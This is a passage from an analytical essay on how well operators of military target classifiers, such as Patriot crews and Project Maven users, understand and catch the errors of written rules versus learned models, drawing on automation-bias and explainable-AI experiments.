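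The researchers chose questions from areas where they expected trouble, so these results show where the pilots' knowledge had gaps, not what share of the system's rules they knew. The sample was also small, and the pilots had volunteered. But lack of practice explains only some of the errors. The experienced pilots did clearly better than the newcomers on just three tasks, and even there they had gaps. Five of the 14 experienced pilots didn't know what the computer would do if they asked for too steep a climb, and neither did any of the six newcomers.

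Some of the pilots were surprised by their own mistakes. One commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods found more problems in the simulator than their survey had led them to expect, so they suspected that pilots generally overestimated their understanding. This evidence is rough because it compares one group's opinions with another group's performance. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the Patriot soldiers' ratings of their own skill at countering wrong classifications.

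If rules were easy to learn because people had written them, these airline pilots should have known the rules of the flight management system. The 14 pilots had flown about 8,500 hours on average, around 1,000 of them in highly automated cockpits. Their airline's 737-300 training ended with a four-hour simulator check that included the system. They used it at work, and the airline had no enemy that would give it a reason to keep the rules from them. A Patriot control officer in 2003 could start the job after about eight months of preparation and might never have seen a false label in training. That officer was unlikely to have known the Patriot computer's unusual behaviour better than the pilots knew that of the flight management system.

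A defender of written rules could reply that a flight computer is harder to learn than a target classifier. It has many modes that affect one another, while the invented missile rule has three conditions. Pilots can also avoid the parts they don't understand. Sarter and Woods found that pilots kept to a few familiar methods and turned to simpler controls when short of time. An operator who has to deal with a classifier's labels on every watch might learn how it behaves better than pilots learn the flight computer.

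The takeoff rule weakens this reply, because it has a single threshold and most of the pilots still overlooked what followed from it. More likely, they seldom had to abort a takeoff at such a low speed, so everyday flying never exposed the gap in their understanding. Air defence crews have the same problem if their computer is usually right, because they seldom encounter a wrong label.

Pilots still had trouble understanding automation after the early 1990s. According to the journalist David Learmount, a 1996 review by the FAA, the U.S. aviation regulator, found that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of how automation worked and what its limits were. An aviation working group quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) said that design and training had improved greatly over the previous decade, but that incident reports still suggested crews had difficulty with the automation.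 These reports suggest that better training had not removed the problem, though they don't show how many pilots would have failed a test like Sarter and Woods's.

### Trust in aids that identify targets

Experiments with target-identification aids are closer to the work of an air defence crew, but most of them measure trust, reliance or accuracy rather than knowledge of the aid's rules. Suppose an aid labels 100 targets and gets 80 right. One user accepts every label, while another rejects 15 of the 20 wrong labels and 15 of the 80 right ones. Both finish with 80 correct answers, although the second user followed the aid only 70 per cent of the time. The second user also knew something about when the aid fails, but neither the accuracy score nor a questionnaire about trust would measure that knowledge. The results also don't show whether either user could predict the aid's next label.

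*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies at Cameron University in Oklahoma on how people use imperfect aids. Participants searched images for camouflaged soldiers, and they trusted the aid more after learning why it might make mistakes. An explanation can make a mistake seem limited to certain images, when it could otherwise make the whole aid look useless.

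More trust is an improvement only if the user trusted the aid too little before. People who learned that an aid mistook shadows for soldiers could check the images with shadows themselves and accept the aid's other answers. They could also feel reassured by the explanation and check nothing. Their ratings of trust would rise in both cases. A lecture on why Patriot mislabels aircraft might therefore make a crew more comfortable with the computer but no better at catching its errors.

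People can know how often an aid fails without knowing why. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied people who used a combat identification aid with or without knowing its reliability. A soldier who is told that an aid is right 80 per cent of the time knows how much to trust its answers on average, but not which answers are likely to be wrong or which features of a target led to each answer. Knowing the figure would therefore not meet most of the tests of understanding used for the invented rule.

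*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian defence project that included three experiments on the reliability of combat identification aids. Participants' trust guided how they used the aid, but it didn't always match how well the aid worked. When the display showed reliability with a graphic that became visibly degraded, participants' sensitivity rose, which in such experiments usually means that they were better at telling one kind of target from another. Integrating the reliability information with the rest of the display, instead of showing it separately, led to more appropriate reliance on the aid.

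An engineer can measure and display how often a learned classifier is right as easily as for a written rule, so this kind of help doesn't require anyone to be able to read the rule. The figure does have to be accurate where the operator is working. The 80 per cent may come from a test range with few friendly vehicles, and the same aid could do much worse in a crowded battle.

Soldiers have also tried an unreliable aid with live ammunition. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, 12 military police soldiers decided whether to shoot at friendly or enemy targets while wearing goggles that dimmed their view to varying degrees. Their rifles carried an identification system that was right either every time or 60 per cent of the time. Both the goggles and the system's reliability had statistically significant effects. This setting is more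 realistic than a search through images, but the result concerns decisions under poor conditions and doesn't show how well the soldiers understood the aid. A soldier who shot at the wrong target may have misunderstood the aid, or understood it well but been unable to see.

### Knowledge of AI and wrong advice

An operator may not know the rules of a particular aid but still have general knowledge of how such systems fail. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined whether this kind of background goes with better judgement in *Bending the automation bias curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice presented as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst,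 and could change their answer.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a later study that used the same task, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report that the relation between AI background and automation bias resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate their knowledge, while better-informed people judge theirs more accurately. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an operator more likely to accept a wrong answer, but a survey of people who already differ in background can't show whether a course would have that effect.

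The "background" in this finding was mostly exposure to AI. Horowitz and Kahn weighted familiarity and experience at two fifths each and factual knowledge at only one fifth, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The participants also had no real classifier to understand. The researchers decided at random whether the supposed algorithm gave right or wrong advice, so its errors had no pattern for participants to find.

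For the 2026 study, 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point did the task in May 2025. Kahn and her co-authors compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could find the answer by looking carefully at the aircraft. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, they estimated that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of switching to the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

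This is encouraging for the Army, but it is weak evidence that knowledge of AI protects people from automation bias. The cadets scored higher on the index of AI background, but in the combined sample the index didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. Other differences between the groups may explain the result. In practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Practice scores didn't predict the errors either, but five rounds give only a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took part three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

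The cadets did give more weight to information about the source of the advice. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The young civilians changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made little difference to the cadets. Their response to the testing descriptions looks like sensible use of a reliability label, though the label was only a sentence on the screen and did not reflect how reliable the advice actually was.

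Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably inflated. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 easy rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet had already given the advised answer. Keeping a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as rejecting the AI.

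The experiment did not measure errors of omission either, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Participants always received explicit advice after their first judgement, so the results can't show how people interpret a missing mark, as the Gettysburg's crew had to.

### Students and cadets as substitutes for crews

In an essay that opens the 1993 report, Woods argues that laboratory results often don't carry over to working crews. Psychologists tend to study one person solving a simple problem without tools. In a cockpit or control room, several people share the work, use instruments they know well, and face periods of calm followed by sudden pressure. A simple task may leave out what makes the real work difficult. On the Vincennes, for example, one sailor mistakenly reported an F-14, and his report influenced what others believed. Experiments on students working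 alone don't capture how colleagues mislead or correct one another.

Students differ from crews in ways that could bias the results in either direction. They have spent minutes with the aid instead of months, so they probably know less about how it behaves. But they haven't watched it succeed hundreds of times. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Failures every few trials remind users to check the aid. A crew whose Patriot computer mislabels a track once in several months gets few such reminders, so an experiment with a poor aid may underestimate how readily that crew accepts a wrong label.

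West Point cadets are a better substitute for operators than most students, because they will become Army officers and their studies include military decision-making. But in the easier rounds of the aircraft task, they could see enough of the three features to check the advice themselves, even though the researchers had obscured the pictures to varying degrees. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, saw a symbol on a radar screen. The cadets also had no reason to fear that a missile would hit them if they took too long, and no instructor had spent months teaching them to trust the machine and fire early.

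## Experiments comparing simple rules with learned models

To test directly whether operators understand written rules better than learned models, researchers could train one group of operators on a written rule and another on an equally accurate neural network, then ask both groups to predict their classifier's labels and reject the wrong ones. No one seems to have done this with air defence crews. Computer scientists have done parts of it with students, teachers, real estate workers and volunteers recruited online, using models that estimate things like apartment prices, incomes and exam results.

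The "simple" models in these experiments are mostly small learned ones, like the missile formula with four numbers, rather than rules that an engineer wrote. The experiments therefore compare short models with long ones and visible models with hidden ones. This is still close to an operator's situation, because someone who reads "at least 250 metres per second" on a card can't tell whether an engineer chose the figure or a program fitted it, and doesn't need to know.

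### Scoring a person's predictions

Researchers measure simulatability in two ways. In a forward test, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In a counterfactual test, the person sees an input with its output, and then predicts what the model will do with a changed version. For example, an examiner might show that the learned missile formula labels the descending jet a missile, and ask what happens if the jet eases its descent from 12 degrees to 9. (The score falls from 0.5 to −0.1, so the label changes to "other".)

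To test whether explanations help, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, scored how well people predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing one. In an invented example, an operator watches the learned missile formula label some tracks and concludes that it labels anything descending at 10 degrees or more a missile. The operator uses that rule to predict ten labels. An explanation then shows that speed alone can be enough, and the operator predicts the same ten labels again, this time also expecting "missile" for anything heading for the radar at 500 metres per second or more.

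| Speed (m/s), descent, degrees off the line | Real object | Model's label | First prediction | Second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700, 35, 1 | missile | missile | missile | missile |
| 600, 20, 2 | missile | missile | missile | missile |
| 450, 12, 0 | missile | missile | missile | missile |
| 230, 0, 20 | airliner | other | other | other |
| 60, 2, 10 | helicopter | other | other | other |
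| 270, 12, 3 | friendly jet | missile | missile | missile |
| 500, 0, 0 | friendly jet | missile | other | missile |
| 550, 2, 1 | friendly jet | missile | other | missile |
| 200, 12, 4 | missile | other | missile | missile |
| 220, 15, 8 | missile | other | missile | missile |

The operator gets six of the ten labels right the first time and eight the second, so the measured benefit of the explanation is 20 percentage points. With one operator and ten tracks, this difference could easily be luck, and a real experiment needs many operators and many tracks.

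The choice of tracks matters as much as their number. With only the first five, easy tracks, the explanation would have looked useless. Half of the model's labels in the table are wrong, so an operator who knew nothing about the model but correctly named every object would score five out of ten. On ordinary traffic, where the model might be right 99 times in 100, the same operator would score 99 per cent. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs of each kind. They also kept the examples they explained separate from the ones they tested, because some explanations contain the model's answer.

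More recent studies keep the same basic design. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify a series of measurements over time, which resembles a radar track more than a table of incomes does. They had 20 practice trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it. Some researchers also have language models make the predictions, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both language models and human users. Using language models is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanation. A good score would then reveal little about what a person could learn from the same explanation.

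### A price formula that people could read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, that tested how well people could predict a model's output and catch its errors. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, but the model used all eight for some participants and only two for others. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions.

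The two-feature model predicted an apartment's price by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. The eight-feature model kept those two weights and added six more. Both explained 82 per cent of the variation in prices, and on ordinary apartments they gave the same predictions after rounding. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

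The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, everyone estimated the prices of 12 new ones. Those with a model first guessed its prediction, then saw it, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-feature model guessed its predictions clearly better than the other groups. Those who could see all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

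Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included apartments that the model would price badly wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, because it didn't account for the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants without a model gave better estimates than those who had one.

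The other three experiments tested whether this result would hold up.

| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of visible weights on catching large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Worse on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the U.S. median | Worse on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw a model | No significant difference |
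| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Seeing the weights didn't help people catch the errors in any of the four experiments. Whether it did harm depended on the order of the task and on the display. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. They also suspect that the guessing task affected people's own estimates. People who couldn't see the weights assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. That low guess then influenced their own estimate, which came closer to a sensible price even though they understood the model less well.

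Something similar could happen at a radar console. An operator who knows the criteria for an anti-radiation missile will not be surprised when the computer gives that label to a descending jet, because the rule has worked as written. An operator who wrongly expects the computer to allow for the nearby airfield might be startled by the label and look again. But the same expectation could also lead an operator to trust the label, which is a reason to test crews rather than keep them ignorant of the criteria.

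In a pilot version of the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments made first estimates for a new one that were closer to the model's prediction, even before they saw that prediction. They had apparently adopted the formula as their own method. A crew that has memorised the computer's criteria might likewise use them to judge a track, and then mistake the computer's agreement for independent confirmation.

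The third experiment suggests a remedy, which is to have people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, participants also made a judgement before receiving advice, so the results may understate how much a label sways an operator who sees it first. On a Patriot console, the operator usually sees the computer's symbol first, and there may be no time to reverse the order.

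The warning in the fourth experiment would be quicker to use, and it could work for both neural networks and written rules. But the researchers knew which apartments were unusual and attached the warning by hand. A weapon would have to detect unusual tracks automatically, and would sometimes attach the warning to a real missile.

The "black box" in these experiments was a linear model of the same kind as the visible one, but with its weights hidden. An engineer could have disclosed those weights at any time. The experiments therefore tested the effect of what Burrell calls secrecy, rather than the difference between a rule and a neural network. Their results suggest that telling the Patriot crews of 2003 the exact criteria would have made them better at predicting labels, but not necessarily better at rejecting false ones.

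Being able to read the model helped the researchers who designed the test, though it didn't help the participants. The researchers found the apartments that the model would get wrong by looking at its large weight on bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a real black box. An air defence engineer could likewise read a system's rules to find tracks it would dangerously misclassify, and put them into a training exercise.

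### Explanations for models too complex to read

Hase and Bansal used real but small neural networks. One predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The other, which had two hidden layers of 50 units each, predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers.

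Before they saw any explanation, the students correctly predicted the review network's output about 63 per cent of the time and the income network's about 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the forward tests, they had studied only 16 examples at that point and couldn't look back at them. People can therefore learn something about a network's behaviour without reading its weights, but these students still made many errors.

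The students then saw one of five types of explanation. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. Anchor does something similar but produces an if-then rule. A third method shows which changes would flip the output, a fourth shows which stored example the input most resembles, and the fifth combines the other four.

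LIME improved participants' predictions of the income network's output by about 11 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 2 to 20. The stored examples improved counterfactual predictions by 9 to 10 points. Hase and Bansal found no other clear gain in their main comparisons, whether they grouped the answers by type of data or by type of test. They made 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about one would look significant by chance, so even these two gains need to be replicated. The groups were also small enough that the study could have missed a useful effect.

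Anchor is the most relevant method for weapons, because it gives people a short rule to stand in for a network. It had no clear effect. One example shows why such a rule may be less useful than it looks. The network judged the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and Anchor's rule consisted of the single word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the output for a version in which the word was "teary" and some others had changed too. The rule applied only to sentences containing "bittersweet", so it told them nothing about the new one. The invented missile rule has no such gap, because it gives a label to every track. (Whether a rule of Anchor's kind matches what the network really computes is a further problem, and one for engineers.)

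Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Their ratings didn't predict whether they would get the next answer right. The combined explanation was among the best liked but produced no clear improvement. Armies could be misled in the same way if they ask soldiers whether a display helps them understand a classifier. The airline pilots' surprise at the gaps in their own knowledge also suggests this.

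In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) questioned whether readable models are easier to understand. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group saw models that predicted which students would fail, and the real estate group saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one readable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree, and one black box. The black box was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Some people also saw estimates, made with a method called SHAP, of how much each input had contributed to the forest's output.

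Participants predicted a model's output for one student or house and named the model's most important input. There was no significant difference on either task between readable models as a group and black boxes as a group. People found the readable models more confusing. Many picked the input at the top of a decision tree diagram as the most important, contrary to the instructions. Bell and colleagues conclude that users can learn what a model does without knowing how it works, as they do with a television.

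The experiment could have missed a sizeable advantage for readable models, because each person made only one prediction for each model. That gave 160 answers per group in each field. If about 70 per cent of the answers were right, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be around 10 percentage points. The test also used only four students or houses. The random forest predicted the outcome correctly for about 87 per cent of students, so a teacher who could guess which students would fail would often have matched its predictions without knowing anything about random forests.

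Everyone, including the black-box group, received an overview of the model that listed how important each input was overall. Bell and colleagues therefore compared a complex model accompanied by a short, sensible summary with a simple model accompanied by a formula or diagram. The summary may have been more useful than the formula or diagram. Air defence crews could get a similar summary for a learned classifier that uses named measurements such as speed and height, but a list of important inputs would mean little for a classifier that uses pixels.

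### How understanding changes with the length of a rule

Studies that vary the length of a rule better reflect the difference between the invented missile rule and a real weapon's software. They usually use decision sets, which are collections of if-then lines from which the reader picks the one that applies. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan et al., 2018) found that almost every added complication slowed people down. Adding lines or new concepts slowed them much more than repeating the same variable.

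A "new concept" is a term that the rule set defines in one place and uses in another. An air defence rule set might define "inbound" as closing on the radar and within 5 degrees of the direct line, and use "inbound" in six other lines. This makes those lines shorter, but a reader has to find the definition, check both conditions, and remember the result while reading on.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) timed students who learned to use several kinds of rule model and then predicted two cases with each. The students took less than half as long with rule sets from a method designed to keep them small as with models from two older methods. Summarising earlier work, *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports that a rule's size and repeated terms can affect how accurately people use it and how confident they are, but adds that nobody has fully investigated how the various kinds of complexity affect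 understanding.

According to the same summary, people interpreted independent if-then lines more accurately and quickly than chains of "if, else if, else". In a chain, the eighth line applies only when the conditions in the first seven are false. A reader who skips to the line about fast, descending objects can get the wrong answer if the object also gave a valid IFF reply, because line three, which covers such replies, applies first.

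These studies usually let people read the rule while they used it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), for instance, measured how accurately and quickly people could apply decision sets they could see, in settings including recipes and medical cases. A Patriot operator in an engagement would have to work from memory, with other tracks on the screen. A longer rule would therefore probably slow an operator more than it slowed people in the studies, though regular practice would reduce some of that delay.

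### Image classifiers and military users

The most common explanation for an image classifier's output is a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected it. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants predicted a classifier's output and described what they thought it responded to. When they saw maps, 84 per cent of the features they mentioned were the kind a map can highlight, such as fur patterns, a larger share than without maps. The maps changed what people noticed, but a person who notices that a network responds to an aircraft's nose may still not know which noses it will mistake for a missile.

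Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested saliency maps with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that their usefulness varied widely. They argue that better maps won't be enough and that users need other kinds of information. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, also finds mixed effects. In one experiment, maps helped people find biases in a model, although working with them took a lot of effort. In another, maps made people more likely to agree with a wrong label on a picture altered to fool the classifier, a situation an enemy would try to create.

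Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong answers outside image recognition. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people, in which those who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendations, including wrong ones.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) provides good evidence on the other side. It found that people without special expertise performed better with an explained AI than with an unexplained one. Those with the unexplained AI overruled about 7.1 per cent of its accurate answers, compared with 4.8 per cent in the other group. That made them 47.9 per cent more likely to overrule the AI when it was right, though the absolute gap was small. Still, overruling a correct missile label can be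 fatal in air defence.

A higher rate of acceptance can therefore be good or bad, and a study has to count good and bad acceptance separately instead of combining them in a single figure for agreement with the AI. To do this, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), an experiment on intrusion-detection software for drones, records each operator's decision before and after the operator sees the interface. Suppose that in 20 cases an operator is wrong at first and the AI is right, and the operator switches in 15 of them. In another 20 cases the operator is right at first and the AI is wrong, and the operator keeps the original answer in only 8. The operator has accepted the AI's correct answers 75 per cent of the time but resisted its errors only 40 per cent of the time.

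*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this distrust and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. One reader of the blog, citing the paper's figures, describes the explanation as three points of source data behind a recommendation. If so, participants learned what information the system had used, but not how it turned that information into a recommendation.

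This finding weakens the assumption that soldiers will accept all of a computer's advice, and it is consistent with the West Point cadets' lower rate of switching to wrong advice. It is weaker evidence about whether soldiers understand a classifier. A person who becomes less averse to an algorithm after seeing its sources may be judging each case better or may only feel reassured, like Dzindolet's participants, who were looking for camouflaged soldiers.

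Hogue's *From Transparency to Agency*, a University of Oklahoma dissertation, also studied the search for camouflaged objects and measured understanding directly. It tested 150 participants, comparing a simple system with an interactive one that explained its detections. The interactive system made people feel more involved but did not significantly improve their understanding, and it raised their trust only a little. Participants generally understood what the systems could do, which may have left little room for improvement.

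Studies of image explanations still test something narrower than what an operator needs. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people from 21 countries looked at saliency maps of pictures containing at least two objects and chose which object the model was focusing on. This is a sensible check that a map is readable, but a person could pass it every time without knowing when the model would give the wrong label.

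The studies from 2025 and 2026 add soldiers, more realistic systems and better measures of reliance, but they do not overturn the findings of the older experiments. There seems to be no published experiment in which people predict how a learned classifier will label radar targets, or in which the same military users work with both a written rule and a network.

### Where a weapon's rules would fall on the scale

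The experiments suggest one hypothesis to test on crews, that people can predict a short, visible rule but not a large model. The apartment experiments support the first half well. The second half is too strong, since students predicted small networks better than chance after 16 examples, and Bell's participants did about as well with random forests as with readable models. Crews might predict a network's ordinary labels well but its errors badly.

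The other hypothesis is that being able to read a rule doesn't by itself help people notice when it is wrong. The evidence for this comes mainly from one team's tests of one formula on people with no training in property valuation. A crew that had studied the missile rule and then practised on friendly jets that meet its criteria might do much better than people who had read a list of weights a few minutes earlier. An army could separate the effect of knowing the criteria from that of seeing typical false alarms by giving one group of operators the criteria, another group a set of false alarms, and a third group both. If the hypothesis is right, the criteria alone will help operators predict the rule's labels but not reject false ones.

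It is harder to say where the rules of Patriot or Aegis would fall between the two-feature formula and a network. The criteria for a single label might fit on a card. Public information about Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles suggests a handful of conditions on the track's flight and its IFF reply. Checking eight conditions is also easier than multiplying eight measurements by their weights and adding the results, so such a rule may be easier to use than the eight-feature price model.

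But a track can qualify for more than one label, and the operator then needs to know the other rules and which rule takes priority. Suppose a system has six classes with five conditions each, and an operator needs two seconds to check a condition. Checking all 30 would take a minute, which is all the time the British board thought the crew that shot down the Tornado had. Hawley estimated that they had less than ten seconds, enough to check at most four conditions. Experienced operators would skip most of the conditions, but they would need to know which ones they could safely skip.

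Weapon software also contains many terms that are defined in one place and used in another, the kind of complexity that slowed readers most in Narayanan's experiments. The word "hostile" in the invented Aegis doctrine statement is defined elsewhere, so an officer can know the statement by heart and still be unable to predict when the ship will fire.

For an operator with a minute to decide, a long set of written rules may therefore be closer to a network than to the two-feature formula in how hard it is to predict. A learned formula with three measurements would be among the easiest classifiers to predict. An army that wants its crews to predict labels should pay more attention to how long a classifier is than to whether a person wrote it.

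A short classifier may be slightly less accurate than a black box. In Bell's comparison, the best readable model and the best black box differed by about one percentage point in overall accuracy, for both students and houses. When the task was to pick out the quarter of houses most likely to be expensive, 85 per cent of the black box's choices were correct, against 78 per cent of the readable model's. Both models worked from tables of named facts, as a classifier that uses speed, height and heading would. Raw infrared pictures contain no such table, so engineers who want a short formula must first build software to extract meaningful measurements from the pixels, and that software may itself be a neural network.

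## Learned target recognition in military service

The Pentagon began Project Maven, its best-known programme for recognising targets with neural networks, in 2017, when its drones were filming far more video than its analysts could watch. The programme's main product is the Maven Smart System, map-based software whose lead contractor is Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer-vision models search live video from drones and satellites and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user can check the label, compare the weapons that could reach the target, order a strike and watch the result on one screen.

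A Patriot operator saw a symbol and some numbers, but a Maven user can look at the picture inside the box. Even someone who knows nothing about the network can see that a supposed tank is a tractor. The picture helps less when the network misses a tank, because there is no box to check and the user would have to search the whole video.

### What soldiers knew about Maven's weaknesses

Maven recognised tanks about 60 per cent of the time, according to figures reported in 2024, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that helped develop the system. Its training pictures mostly showed deserts, and its recognition rate was lower elsewhere. Snow and damaged tanks caused problems for the system in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project.

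A soldier can't tell from an average recognition rate how well a model works in snow. Suppose three quarters of the test pictures showed clear ground and one quarter showed snow. A model that recognised 70 per cent of the tanks on clear ground and 30 per cent in snow would average 60 per cent, and so would a model that recognised 60 per cent in both. The average also doesn't measure how often a yellow box is wrong, which depends on how many other objects the model marks as tanks.

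Some soldiers did notice when the system failed. For *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the Corps's exercises. Soldiers recalled seeing an algorithm do worse as the weather changed. They told the developers, who improved it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling. Probasco calls this "justified skepticism" and contrasts it with the soldiers' early belief that the technology didn't work.

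These soldiers could also ask the people who built the software questions about it. Company engineers sat beside them in exercises and went with them on deployments, teaching them to use the system and noting what frustrated them. The developers worked in 90-day cycles that ended in an exercise, so a complaint could lead to a change within months. The Patriot crews of 2003 had nothing comparable, although the Army already knew from its own tests that their system misclassified tracks.

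The comparison makes Maven look somewhat better than it should. Probasco chose the Corps because its project had succeeded, and her evidence on failures consists of a few recollections. Users can also notice a fall in accuracy more easily than they can predict one, but only if they see the right answer soon afterwards. Somebody knows where the tanks are in an exercise, but in a war a user may not learn for days whether a label was right, if ever.

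Frequent updates can also make a soldier's knowledge obsolete. A soldier who discovers in June that the network fails in fog may still distrust it in fog in September, after the developers have fixed the fault. The new version may also do worse on something the old one handled well, such as vehicles under trees. Unless the developers test for such changes and announce them, users have to discover them on their own.

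Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that relies here on an interview with Manson, writes that Maven's training pictures came from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Americans tried to use Maven to follow refugee movements, but it was of little use, and they had to add satellite pictures of Ukraine to the training data. The group doesn't report whether anyone had warned the users. The developers could have done so without understanding the network's weights, by saying where the training pictures came from.

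### Wider use in 2026

By May 2025, the Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, assuming Palantir's claim that the number doubled every six months is correct. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. In March 2026, the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

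The 18th Airborne Corps learned about failures through close contact with engineers, which would be hard to provide for 80,000 people. In DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an official from another Army formation, V Corps, says the goal is "not to make every Soldier an AI expert" but to fit the software to the way the unit fights. That is reasonable, but someone still has to tell soldiers where the network performs badly, and a simpler screen may omit that information.

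Time is another constraint. Army leaders hope that firing units will use the system to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour, according to Probasco, and the Corps's targeting cell had about 20 people. If they divided the targets equally, each person would have 72 seconds per target. That figure is calculated from a hoped-for rate and doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target in Iran.

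The system now contains language models too. A former technical chief of Maven told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time. A user who reads a summary from these models without looking at the pictures loses the simplest way to catch a wrong label.

The best-known error of the war, a strike on a school in Minab, apparently had another source. American investigators considered their own forces likely responsible. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, connects the strike with ageing target databases and a missed note that the building was a school. If so, a user could have known every weakness of the image classifier and still approved the strike. The user needed to know how old and how complete the database entry was, much as the Gettysburg's watch needed to know that IFF was failing.

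Public information about other armies is no better. Israel has used a system called Lavender to search large databases of suspected combatants. According to early reports, its users had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that commanders had set the level of confidence they would accept. That dispute is about how carefully people checked the recommendations and doesn't settle what they knew about the system's typical errors.

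None of these writers reports a test in which Maven or Lavender users predicted the system's label or judged how likely that label was to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues say that the evidence on how armed forces interact with AI is limited. Their own experiment with cadets did not involve a system in service.

### A recogniser that was confidently wrong

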